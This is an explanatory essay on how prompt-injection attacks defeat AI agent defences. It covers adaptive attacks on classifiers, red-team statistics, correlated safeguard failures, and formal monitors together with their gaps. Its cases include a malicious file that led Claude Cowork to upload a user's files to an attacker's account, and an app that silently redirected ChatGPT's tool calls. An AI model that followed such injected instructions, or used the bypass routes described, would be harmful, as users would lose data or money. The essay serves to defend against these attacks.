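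The classifiers failed because many of the successful attack texts looked like routine workplace notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real notes. Even at their existing settings, PIGuard and the Protect AI Detector each reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The rule of three gives no upper limit on the success rate of attacks unlike those sampled, as results for GPT-5 Mini show. The fixed attack from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, never succeeded against this model, even without a defence. Zero successes in 80 cases, the number in the subset that Nasr and colleagues used, would put the upper limit on that attack's success rate at about 3.7%. Their search for different attacks succeeded in 75% of cases against the same undefended model.

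Spotlighting lowered the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. These results are also more favourable to the defences than the paper's summary, which concludes that prompting defences add no robustness. Individual searches varied a lot, so the exact differences mean little, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise success. Some of these defences probably still increase the effort an attack takes.

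### What the human attackers added

The human contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it pools hundreds of people against one run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

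Most submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models in the contest, but participants still produced 69 successful injections. In several challenges, the success rate was higher with a defence than without it. This probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried more than the effect of the defences.

Anthropic, which runs its own red team, also reports that human researchers consistently find creative attacks that automated systems miss. An automated test that finds no successful attack therefore doesn't cover some of the most capable attackers. Nasr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about such tests as Anderson did about tiger teams.

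Attack scoring can also be wrong. In the StruQ experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score, even though it revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for this reason. Anthropic's browser test for Claude Opus 4.5 used a smaller Claude model to judge whether each attack had worked, and Anthropic warned that this grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The later test for Opus 5 used a program that checks the environment directly.

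Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence about checks that judge text, not about every defence. In the one small adaptive test of Progent, a rule engine outside the model, adapting the attack did not raise its success rate (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*).

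### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For small *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is at first close to *kp*, so ten attempts are almost ten times as likely to succeed as one. The probability approaches 1 as *k* grows.

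Developers have published enough figures to compare with the formula. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* mistakenly attributes these figures to a coding test. Anthropic's system card describes one, ten and 100 attempts only for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which covers tool use. The coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack software, and the success rates were 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

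The table applies the formula to these and later results. IPI is Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Where the system cards separate results with and without extended thinking (extra reasoning before an answer), the table uses those with it. None of the Claude tests shown had added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
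| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.7, ART | about 0.1% | 100 | about 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

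In every row, the formula predicts more successes than the testers measured, mainly because some cases are much easier to attack than others. The computer-use test for Opus 5 is an extreme example. Its 0.54% success rate over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded on about 7.5% of attempts. The attacker never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, even with repeated attempts.

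More generally, if case *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the share of cases in which the attack succeeds within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. This function is concave in *p*ᵢ, so using the average rate in place of the individual rates overestimates the share whenever the rates differ and *k* > 1.

A simple mixture model fits the ART figures for Opus 4.5 almost exactly. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. The expected success rates are then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. This fit doesn't prove that 37% of cases are safe. If each attempt in those cases had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the overall rate after 100 attempts would hardly change, but after 10,000 attempts, attacks would have succeeded in nearly two-thirds of those cases.

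For Opus 4.7, rounding alone could explain the gap. Anthropic gives the single-attempt rate as "roughly 0.1%". A true rate of 0.05% would predict 4.9% after 100 attempts, and 0.15% would predict 13.9%, so the measured 5–6% is within the range. The fall from 63% to 5–6% may not be a like-for-like improvement between models, because ART has both a set of indirect injections and a combined set that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks, and Anthropic does not specify which set its Opus 4.7 figures cover.

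An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can do better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues' attacking model did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. By contrast, sending the same email again to a model at temperature zero does not improve the attacker's chances. The measurements support the claim that the failure probability rises well above the single-attempt rate and may then level off until the attacker finds a new approach. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* makes a stronger claim than the measurements support, describing the probability as climbing toward certainty under repetition.

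### The latest figures from developers

Trained resistance to attacks has improved. In the coding test, 0.56% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Adding *probes*, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18%. It also reduced the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded from 13 to 4 out of 40.

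In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded on 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Newer or more capable models are not always harder to attack. On the same test, attackers succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

The IPI benchmark allows some comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. The version Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures about its own product and its competitors. The attacks are also a fixed set, selected because they worked on several models, so the benchmark is closer to a static test than Shade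 is.

VentureBeat observed that the Opus 4.8 card, unlike others, reports prompt injection results separately for each kind of environment. Without that breakdown, a buyer can't tell whether a system with a low average attack success rate has a weak browser agent. Long-term trends are also difficult to follow because the benchmarks change. Anthropic, for example, has retired ART because its models were at or near the maximum score.

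### Whether detection and bans make low rates acceptable

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions. The test attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. If failed attempts lead to a ban, a low error rate might be good enough.

A small calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that the defender detects each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that detection stops the attacker for good. The attacker continues until one of these things happens, so the overall chance of success is

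*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

For *p* = 0.56%, the rate for Opus 5 in the coding test, an attacker who is never detected eventually succeeds. If the defender detects one in ten failed attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 5%, and if the defender detects half, to about 1%. In this model, better detection can reduce that chance as much as a much better classifier can.

The calculation holds only if the attacker cannot return. An attacker who can return under 50 new identities, each with a 5% chance of success, has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. In Alice's case, the attacker may not need an account with the service. They send her an email, and the suspicious activity appears on her account, so a ban would lock out the victim. The email provider could block the sender, but the attacker can easily create new addresses.

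Attackers can also buy their own subscription to the assistant, test emails on a copy of Alice's set-up where the defender isn't watching, and send her only the one that worked. Attacks developed on other models can work too. For the Opus 5 coding test, Shade optimised its attacks on earlier models, and they still succeeded against the new one in 13 of 40 scenarios. In Nasr and colleagues' search, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A rate limit would slow such a search, but a patient attacker could finish it within days.

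Anthropic points out that a single malicious text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying the text, the attacker can expect about 1,000 successes from that one text. A company that centrally monitors all these agents may notice the pattern and remove the page, but the first victims will already have lost something.

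Successful attacks may be harder to notice than failed ones. Anthropic explains that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Monitoring that depends on refusals and classifier alerts will therefore miss the cases in which the check failed.

Detection with a low error rate is still reasonable for actions that are easy to reverse, can do only limited damage, and leave visible evidence. Examples include a wrong calendar entry, an edit to a document with a saved history, and a small refund that a shop can recover. Card companies accept some fraud for similar reasons. The expected loss is roughly the number of attacks that reach an agent, times the success rate, times the cost of each success, and an operator can compare it with the cost of stricter controls.

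The same sum is a poor guide when a single successful attack can do ruinous or permanent damage. Examples include leaked medical records, an irreversible transfer of a company's funds, the deletion of the only copy of a database, and a stolen password that gives access to other systems. Someone who notices in time can limit some of this damage, for instance by changing the password. In Alice's case, banning the sender would not recover an account number that had already reached the attacker's server.

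## Decisions spread over several components

Developers who know that one classifier can miss an attack usually add more checks. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that a system can stay safe even if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach because no single technique makes it safe enough. However, the components of an assistant often check different things, and an attack can succeed without any check giving a wrong answer.

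### One request and six components

Suppose Alice's employer connects her assistant to a payment system, and she asks it to pay a supplier's latest invoice. An attacker has sent her a fake invoice with the attacker's bank details and a claim that the accounts team has verified them.

| Component | What it checks | What its developer may take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval filter | Whether Alice may read each message | A later component judges whether a message is genuine |
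| Second agent, which summarises attachments | Nothing; it extracts the payee, the amount and the word "verified" | The main model will question the summary |
| System prompt | Nothing by itself; it tells the model to pay only verified suppliers | The model can find out who is verified |
| Model | Whether the summary describes the supplier as verified | The summary reflects company records |
| Output classifier | Whether the proposed call contains secrets or abusive text | Another component has settled who gets the money |
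| Tool server | Whether the assistant's credential is valid and the fields have the right format | The assistant requests only payments that Alice may make |

Each check can be correct about what it tests and the money can still go to the attacker, because no component compares the bank account with the company's record of the supplier. The tool server could make this comparison, since it receives the final account number. A second output classifier wouldn't help, because it would also look only for secrets and abusive text.

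### When every check must miss

Several checks can also examine the same thing, such as three classifiers that all look for hidden instructions in an email. An attack then gets through only if all of them miss it. If each misses 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If they all miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 5%. It can never exceed the lowest individual miss rate.

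An adaptive attacker can also raise each check's miss rate, as the adaptive attacks on classifiers did.

| Each of three checks misses | All miss, if independent | All miss, if they miss the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 90% |

Most real checks fall between these extremes. For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that both miss:

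*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If two checks each miss 5%, both would miss 0.25% at ρ = 0 but 2.15% at ρ = 0.4, almost nine times as many.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on agents' actions. Yang tested four language models and a rule layer of 174 text patterns on 560 actions that a system should block.

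| Pair | Miss rates alone | Expected if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judge models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rule layer and a judge model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

The median correlation was 0.34 between two judges and close to zero between the rule layer and a judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, arises because certain actions are hard for any model to judge.

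A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other checks. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but those rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

These results support combining different kinds of checks, but they probably overstate how well the rule layer works. Its developers had already tuned or patched the rules on the collections that supplied 473 of the 560 cases. On the other 87, which the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 52.9%, so it would let through about half of what a judge missed. Yang also found no sign of correlation, but this does not prove independence. Yang did not test adaptive attackers, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

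One judge escalated 47 of the 560 cases to a human instead of allowing or blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. An escalation protects Alice only if someone reads it before the action runs, and Yang had no data on whether anyone would.

### Why attackers look for shared misses

Even perfectly independent errors leave an attacker something to find. Let *M*ᵢ be the set of inputs that check *i* misses. Three checks all fail on the intersection

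*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ *M*₃

If three checks each miss 5% of sampled attacks, and their errors are independent, about one sampled attack in 8,000 gets past all three. An attacker needs to find only one such attack. An automated search can score each candidate against all the checks at once, which directs it towards inputs that all of them miss.

A layer that works well against one attack can fail against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences around Vicuna-7B, an old open model. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked every prompt ending in one kind of automatically generated gibberish, but none of 100 prompts made from fluent sentences. Their best defence, a classifier, cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with one-thirtieth of the search budget still succeeded 19% of the time.

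Testing the layers separately doesn't establish how secure the assembled system is. The system can be harder to break than it appears in separate tests, because an attacker who gets the same forbidden answer past two filters with a different text for each still needs one text that passes both. It can also be easier to break, because one layer may change the text that the next one sees, or the layers may share weaknesses. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the assembled stack let through more attacks than the layer-by-layer estimate.

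*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary attack on a layered system had a 0% success rate on a set of harmful requests, while an attack designed against the system's layers had a 71% success rate.

### When any one failure is enough

Alice's account number could leave through Fetch, Send, a link in the summary, an image that loads automatically, or a message to a second agent. Suppose each route has its own check, which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent and the attacker tries every route once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

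1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Here, overlap between failures lowers the total failure rate instead of raising it. If all five checks failed on the same occasions, the total would be 1%, and it can't exceed 5% regardless of overlap. An attacker who can identify the weakest route can also concentrate on it.

Real systems combine both patterns, with several checks on each route and several routes to the same harm. Suppose four of Alice's routes each have three independent checks that each miss 5% of attacks, and the fifth route has only one such check. The total chance that an attack gets through is then about 5.05%, almost all of it from the fifth route. Adding checks to the other four could lower the total by no more than about 0.05 percentage points. If the fifth route has no check, the attacker can use it to avoid the checks on the other four.

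When any one of several checks can block a request, each added check can also block more harmless requests. Three checks that each wrongly block 1% of requests may together wrongly block up to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated layer by layer that their seven-part stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Adding layers to reduce misses can therefore make a system much less useful.

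### What gets lost between components

A check can also fail because an earlier component removed the information it needed. For example, a retrieval filter might detect that an invoice came from outside the company but pass on only its text. *CONTINUITY* states as a theorem that if a later decision depends on a field an earlier component dropped, some two requests will look identical at the later check but need different answers. The check must either refuse both or risk accepting the wrong one. Using a more capable model for the check doesn't solve this unless the model can recover the missing field from a trusted source.

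A component can also pass on labels in a form that the next component doesn't use. *AgentKernel* reports that the separate packages in current agent systems have incompatible provenance labels, and that agents often identify themselves by self-declared names.

The user's identity is easy to lose at a tool server. If the assistant connects to the payment system through one shared service account, the payment system can check only whether the assistant is allowed to make payments. It can't check whether the request came from Alice, who is allowed to approve payments, or from an intern who isn't.

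Anthropic describes a reported flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, in which a similar loss of identity let data escape. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account.

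The network check allowed the upload because its destination was approved, and the server accepted it because it looked like any other customer's request. Neither verified that the upload belonged to Cowork's user, and the files ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because the server could not tell where the request came from.

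Summaries can make untrusted text look more reliable than its source. *AgentKernel* gives a hypothetical example in which one agent reviews a proposed code change and another deploys it. An attacker leaves a malicious comment on the change, and the reviewing agent includes the comment's content in a summary. The system stores the summary in memory and later retrieves it as trusted context. The deploying agent then releases the attacker's code.

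A second agent can still improve security. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can keep untrusted content away from the main agent by returning structured facts instead of raw text. This works only if the main agent doesn't trust those facts more than the raw text just because they came from its own sub-agent. In Alice's case, the second agent can safely return an account number, but if it describes the number as "verified", it is still repeating the attacker's claim.

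### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its privileges because someone with fewer privileges tricked it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory containing billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records gave the billing file's name as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write there, but it didn't check whether the user was.

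*Confused ChatGPT*, a June 2026 study, found the same problem among third-party apps in ChatGPT. An app cannot call another app's tools, but it can add text to the untagged context they share. The model is the deputy because it reads that text and can call every app's tools.

The researchers built a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app. After the sightseeing app added its text, a user who wanted hotels in Tokyo received results for Osaka. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models they tested, although one needed different wording. Undocumented settings could also hide the added text from the user and give it the priority of a system instruction. The researchers recorded whether the attack worked on each model but gave no success rate, and they used only their own apps and accounts.

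The hotel app received a well-formed search from ChatGPT and had no reason to refuse it. OpenAI reviews apps before it lists them, but an app can fetch new text from its developer's server after the review. When the researchers reported the problem in March 2026, OpenAI ruled it outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, under which prompt injection counts as model behaviour, not a platform flaw. The researchers argue that the problem is a platform flaw because the lack of a boundary between apps is a design choice. They propose a separate context for each app, but concede that a model would still have to judge the text that apps return.

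### How CONTINUITY checks the whole chain

*CONTINUITY*, a September 2026 design by the two founders of ZAST.AI, is meant to carry the missing information through to the final action. Its main example is a payment to a merchant identified by a short name, or alias. A policy gateway approves the payment, and then an adapter replaces the alias with a bank account number. An attacker who controls the adapter can insert their own account number. The adapter's signature will still be valid, and a permit issued afterwards will match the attacker's payment.

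The design uses digital signatures and *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. For the payment, it works as follows.

1. A trusted issuer signs a *root grant* that names the user, the task, the permitted tools and limits such as a maximum amount. A separate entry component signs the first *envelope*, which holds the proposed payment and its context.
2. A provenance service signs a record of where each field came from. If the amount came from an outside invoice, a trusted validator must also sign a *release* that allows this exact value in this field for this task.
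3. Each later component signs a new envelope and a *transition receipt*. The receipt contains hashes of the envelopes before and after the step and the list of fields that changed.
4. When the adapter replaces the alias, it must attach a *witness*, a statement signed by a trusted directory that links this alias to this bank account. An attacker who controls only the adapter can't produce one for their own account.
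5. The *verifier* works out the changes again for itself. It checks that each signer had the right role at that stage and rejects any change that lacks a valid justification.
6. If the whole chain passes, the verifier issues a single-use *permit* for that exact payment.
7. The *finality sink*, which makes the payment, compares the permit with the actual caller and action. It also checks the current policy and any revocations immediately before it pays.

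The main theorem is that every covered action that takes effect has a complete and valid chain back to a root grant, even if the model proposes whatever the attacker wants. The proof is by induction. The first envelope stays within the signed grant. If one envelope is justified, the next is too, because a valid step either leaves a field unchanged, narrows its authority or supplies a valid witness for the change. The last envelope is therefore justified, and the permit limits the sink to the exact action in that envelope.

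The theorem assumes that signatures cannot be forged and that nobody can find two different actions with the same hash. It also requires that each component's assumptions follow from checks already made, that no step adds authority without a new grant, and that no route to the action avoids the sink. These conditions already contain most of the argument, so the proof is short. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the links an engineer needs to check. The proof covers the abstract design, and nobody has formally verified that the 1,523-line Python core implements it correctly.

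The tests used 2,560 generated attacks to compare the full design with partial versions. A version with a gateway and a final permit, but no check on the step between them, allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks. The full design allowed no harm, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and escalated all 200 ambiguous ones.

The designers wrote all the attacks, 20 variations on each of 32 faults in four settings, and the tests involved no language model. The rule of three would therefore be misleading, and *CONTINUITY* warns against reading the zero as a real-world failure rate. The comparison is still good evidence that two sound checks can leave a gap between them.

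*CONTINUITY* nearly turns distributed checks back into one decision. The gateway and adapter supply evidence, the verifier decides whether that evidence justifies the payment, and the sink enforces the verdict. Other components still make some judgements, though. If the validator misreads an invoice, or the directory lists the wrong account, the verifier will accept the error as long as the signatures are valid and the limits are met. As with Alice's five routes, a false statement from any one trusted issuer can be enough to cause harm. The root grant still limits the damage, unless the attacker also controls the issuer of root grants.

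The design also depends on complete mediation, so the operator must find every payment route and connect it to a sink. When the designers removed this condition, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, even though the signatures and permits on the normal route still worked.

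## One enforcement point: its conditions and its proof

*CONTINUITY* needs receipts and witnesses because several components change a payment before it reaches the place where it takes effect. A simpler design puts one check at that place, outside the model, and requires every consequential action to pass it. The check bases its decision on the proposed action and its own records, so the model can propose any action.

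This makes it possible to prove a claim about every output the model could produce, rather than report an error rate, because the proof treats the model as an unknown source of proposals. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, an early proposal from 2024, took this approach. Its analyser compares each proposed action with hard rules and raises an error if it would break one, instead of trying to detect injections.

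### The proof

Let *s* be the current state of everything the rule mentions, and let δ(*s*, *a*) be the state that would follow if action *a* ran. An *invariant* *I* is a condition that should hold in every state. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a monitor from Google DeepMind and others for agents that run shell commands, define the monitored step as

next state = δ(*s*, *a*) if the check allows *a* in *s*, and *s* if the check denies it

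The proof has three premises.

- Start: the initial state *s*₀ satisfies *I*.
- Decision: the check allows *a* in *s* only if δ(*s*, *a*) satisfies *I*.
- Routes: nothing changes the state except a monitored step.

The claim is that the state satisfies *I* after any finite sequence of proposals *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Before any proposal, the state satisfies *I* by the start premise. Suppose the claim holds after *k* proposals and the model makes another. If the check denies the new proposal, the state still satisfies *I* because it does not change. If the check allows the proposal, the new state satisfies *I* by the decision premise. The routes premise rules out any other change in between. The claim therefore holds after *k* + 1 proposals, and by induction after any finite number.

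David and colleagues prove the same result with the history of actions as the state, which lets the monitor enforce a budget. For example, if the budget is 10,000 web requests, the monitor allows the 10,000th and denies the next. They checked the proof with Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

### The rule on Alice's assistant

An example is the rule "no message to an address outside the contact list". Let *K* be Alice's contact list, fixed for the session, and let *L* be the log of messages sent or queued. The invariant is that every recipient in *L* belongs to *K*. *L* starts empty, so the invariant holds at first. If the model proposes a message to a set of recipients *R*, the check allows it exactly when *R* ⊆ *K*. An allowed message therefore adds only recipients from *K* to the log, and the invariant still holds.

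If the attacker's email causes the model to try to send the account number to an outside address, the check denies the call. It does so however many times the attacker rewords the email, because the wording doesn't affect whether the address is in *K*.

New mail arrives without passing the check, but this doesn't violate the routes premise, because it changes neither *L* nor *K*. If a rule depends on what the assistant has read, the monitor would also have to update its state after each read, as Dongol's monitor does when it removes Fetch.

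The theorem guarantees only this rule. Fetching a web page does not count as sending a message under the rule, so the account number could still leak through a URL without violating the invariant. Protecting the number would require another rule about Fetch.

### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose an injection schedules a message to the attacker for tomorrow morning, and the operator installs the check afterwards. The start premise is then false because the queue already contains an outside address. The message goes out without a new call to Send, so the check cannot stop it. The operator therefore has to inspect the queue and any forwarding rules before relying on the proof.

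The decision premise fails if the check reads the "To" field but ignores blind copies. It also fails if the check examines the wrong state. If it tests only whether the log is clean so far, it will allow the first message to the attacker and find the problem afterward. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) makes this point about its own induction proof, which works because the system establishes the invariant on the state after each approved action.

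Simultaneous actions can also break the decision premise. Suppose two web requests arrive together when David and colleagues' count stands at 9,999. If the monitor compares both with the old count, it will allow both. One remedy is to deduct each request from the quota as part of the check. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a monitor written in Lean, deducts quotas and uses up approvals before the tool runs.

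The routes premise fails if Alice's assistant has a calendar tool that emails invitations to guests. The model can create an event with the account number in its title and invite the attacker, and the calendar service then emails the number without any call to Send. David and colleagues note that such a bypass leaves their theorem true but inapplicable. Vetting tools beforehand cannot fully solve the problem, because no procedure can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. David and colleagues recommend confining new tools to a sandbox that can communicate with the outside only through the monitor.

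An attacker can also change the data the rule reads. If the assistant has a tool for saving contacts, an injected instruction can make it add the attacker's address to the contact list *K* and then send the message. Every recipient in the log is in *K*, so the invariant holds, but the rule no longer protects Alice. The proof above excluded this by assuming that *K* stays fixed for the session, so the software has to prevent the model from changing the list.

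### Provably Secure Agent Guardrail

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, apply the induction to agents that transfer money or handle confidential files. They assume that the model is the adversary and that it has access to every rule and can split a forbidden goal into harmless-looking actions, but cannot alter or bypass the checking software. Each action goes through the following steps.

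1. The model writes the action as a record *j* with fixed fields, such as the type "transfer" and an amount. A parser rejects any record that doesn't fit the format.
2. A fixed translation turns the record into a logical formula *F*(*j*). The model also supplies proof code, but the system does not trust it and takes the parameters from the action record.
3. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together, examines *s* ∧ *F*(*j*) ∧ Φ. Here *s* describes the current state and Φ contains the safety rules.
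4. If the constraints are consistent, the action runs. If they contradict each other, the system blocks it.

In their main example, the state consists of the total sent so far *o*, the daily limit ℓ and the agent's privilege level *p*, which start at 0, 500 and 1. The rules are

*o* ≤ ℓ, and if ℓ ≠ 500 then *p* ≥ 10

Suppose the agent tries to move 600 in three transfers of 200. The first two bring the total to 200 and then 400, which the rules allow. The third would bring it to 600, which contradicts *o* ≤ 500. A check that compared each transfer separately with the limit would have passed all three. If the agent tries to raise the limit instead, the rule on privilege blocks the change.

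The mechanism is ordinary constraint checking, although Wu and colleagues describe blocked actions as logical paradoxes and invoke Gödel and Turing. In this example, a short program with two comparisons would give the same verdicts as the solver. A solver is more useful when many rules interact.

Their theorem is that every reachable state satisfies Φ if every action passes the monitor. The proof is the induction above, with "contradictory" meaning denied and "consistent" meaning permitted. Consistency means only that some assignment of values satisfies the formula. This establishes safety if the formula fixes the next state completely, but the published definition of the limit-changing action gives the new limit and the new total without requiring *p* to stay the same. A solver with only those constraints could choose *p* = 10 for the next state and find the change consistent. The written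 argument also relies on the total never falling, but the stated rules do not exclude negative amounts, and a transfer of −500 would restore the whole allowance. The software may well handle both cases, and one more constraint would fix each, but a proof about a simplified system can easily omit such details.

Another scenario ran for 12 rounds on a simulated company network, with Kimi K2.5 acting as the hostile agent. In round six, the agent read a confidential database, which the rules allowed from the internal network. The system then marked the session as tainted. Another rule barred tainted sessions from switching to the public internet, so the checker refused the agent's next attempt to switch, and the agent eventually gave up.

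In the transfer tests, the solver made no errors with any of the five models that produced valid runs, while a judge model's accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not statistical evidence. There were few scenarios, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the solver's perfect score adds little to the proof.

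### Turning a request into a formal action

The proof assumes that the formal record correctly represents the intended action, which Wu and colleagues call *structured intent fidelity*. They acknowledge that turning open-ended language into formal statements is still a research problem. The assumption combines two translations, and only one is necessary for the spending limit.

The model translates the user's words into a record. If Alice asks it to pay her accountant 200 and it writes a record that pays a stranger 200, she loses the money, but the invariant still holds because the total stays within the limit.

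The system then translates the record into a real payment. If the record contains 200 and the payment service treats it as an amount in another currency, the real total can exceed the limit while the checker's total does not. The induction step depends on this translation because it assumes that execution matches the formula and has no other effects.

A rule such as "make only payments that Alice requested" depends on both. The checker would need a formal version of her request, which some component would have to derive from her words. If a language model derived it, the model's mistakes would become mistakes in the rule. Wu and colleagues recognise that adding another model to the parser would bring back the uncertainty they wanted to remove. They also concede that the solver proves only that no action violates the written rules, so an agent can exploit any gap left by a rule the developers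 forgot.

### The two duties behind the proof

The operator of such a system has to show that every action reaches the check and that the check decides correctly. *Securing AI agents*, a post on the sasylabs blog, calls these duties "pointcut completeness" and "advice correctness". The terms are based on aspect-oriented programming, a technique from the 1990s for attaching the same code to many places in a program. The duties correspond to the routes and the decision premises, respectively, and the operator can establish each separately.

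The blog describes FORGE, a monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). One part of FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and the possible dependencies between them. Another intercepts each action and checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language whose queries always finish. The action runs only if the rules derive "allow" and not "deny", so FORGE refuses an action when they derive neither.

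Routing through the check depends on how the operator has set up the system, and a new tool can undo it. Enforcement is more durable when it doesn't rely on each tool's developer to call the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) runs tools in an isolated network where they can reach only the check, so a direct connection to an outside address has no route and fails. In another version, the operating system refuses every destination except the check. Gaps can remain, depending on the level at which the check sits.

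The decision is easier to verify because it is a small program with a written specification. For a policy of 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that seven invariants hold from any starting state and for action sequences of any length. One invariant is that data marked as secret never leaves the local machines. Before a proof exists, a developer can also search for a counterexample, a sequence of allowed actions that leads to a forbidden state. Sistla and colleagues use a language model to write the proofs and search for counterexamples. The model stays outside the trusted computing base because Lean rejects any invalid proof.

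A machine-checked proof can describe a program that differs from the one in use. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting agents' memory, warns that Lean certifies its formal statements but does not certify that the deployed software matches them. *Agenra* reduces this risk by running the same Lean functions whose properties its developers proved, although the Python code that passes calls to those functions has not been proved.

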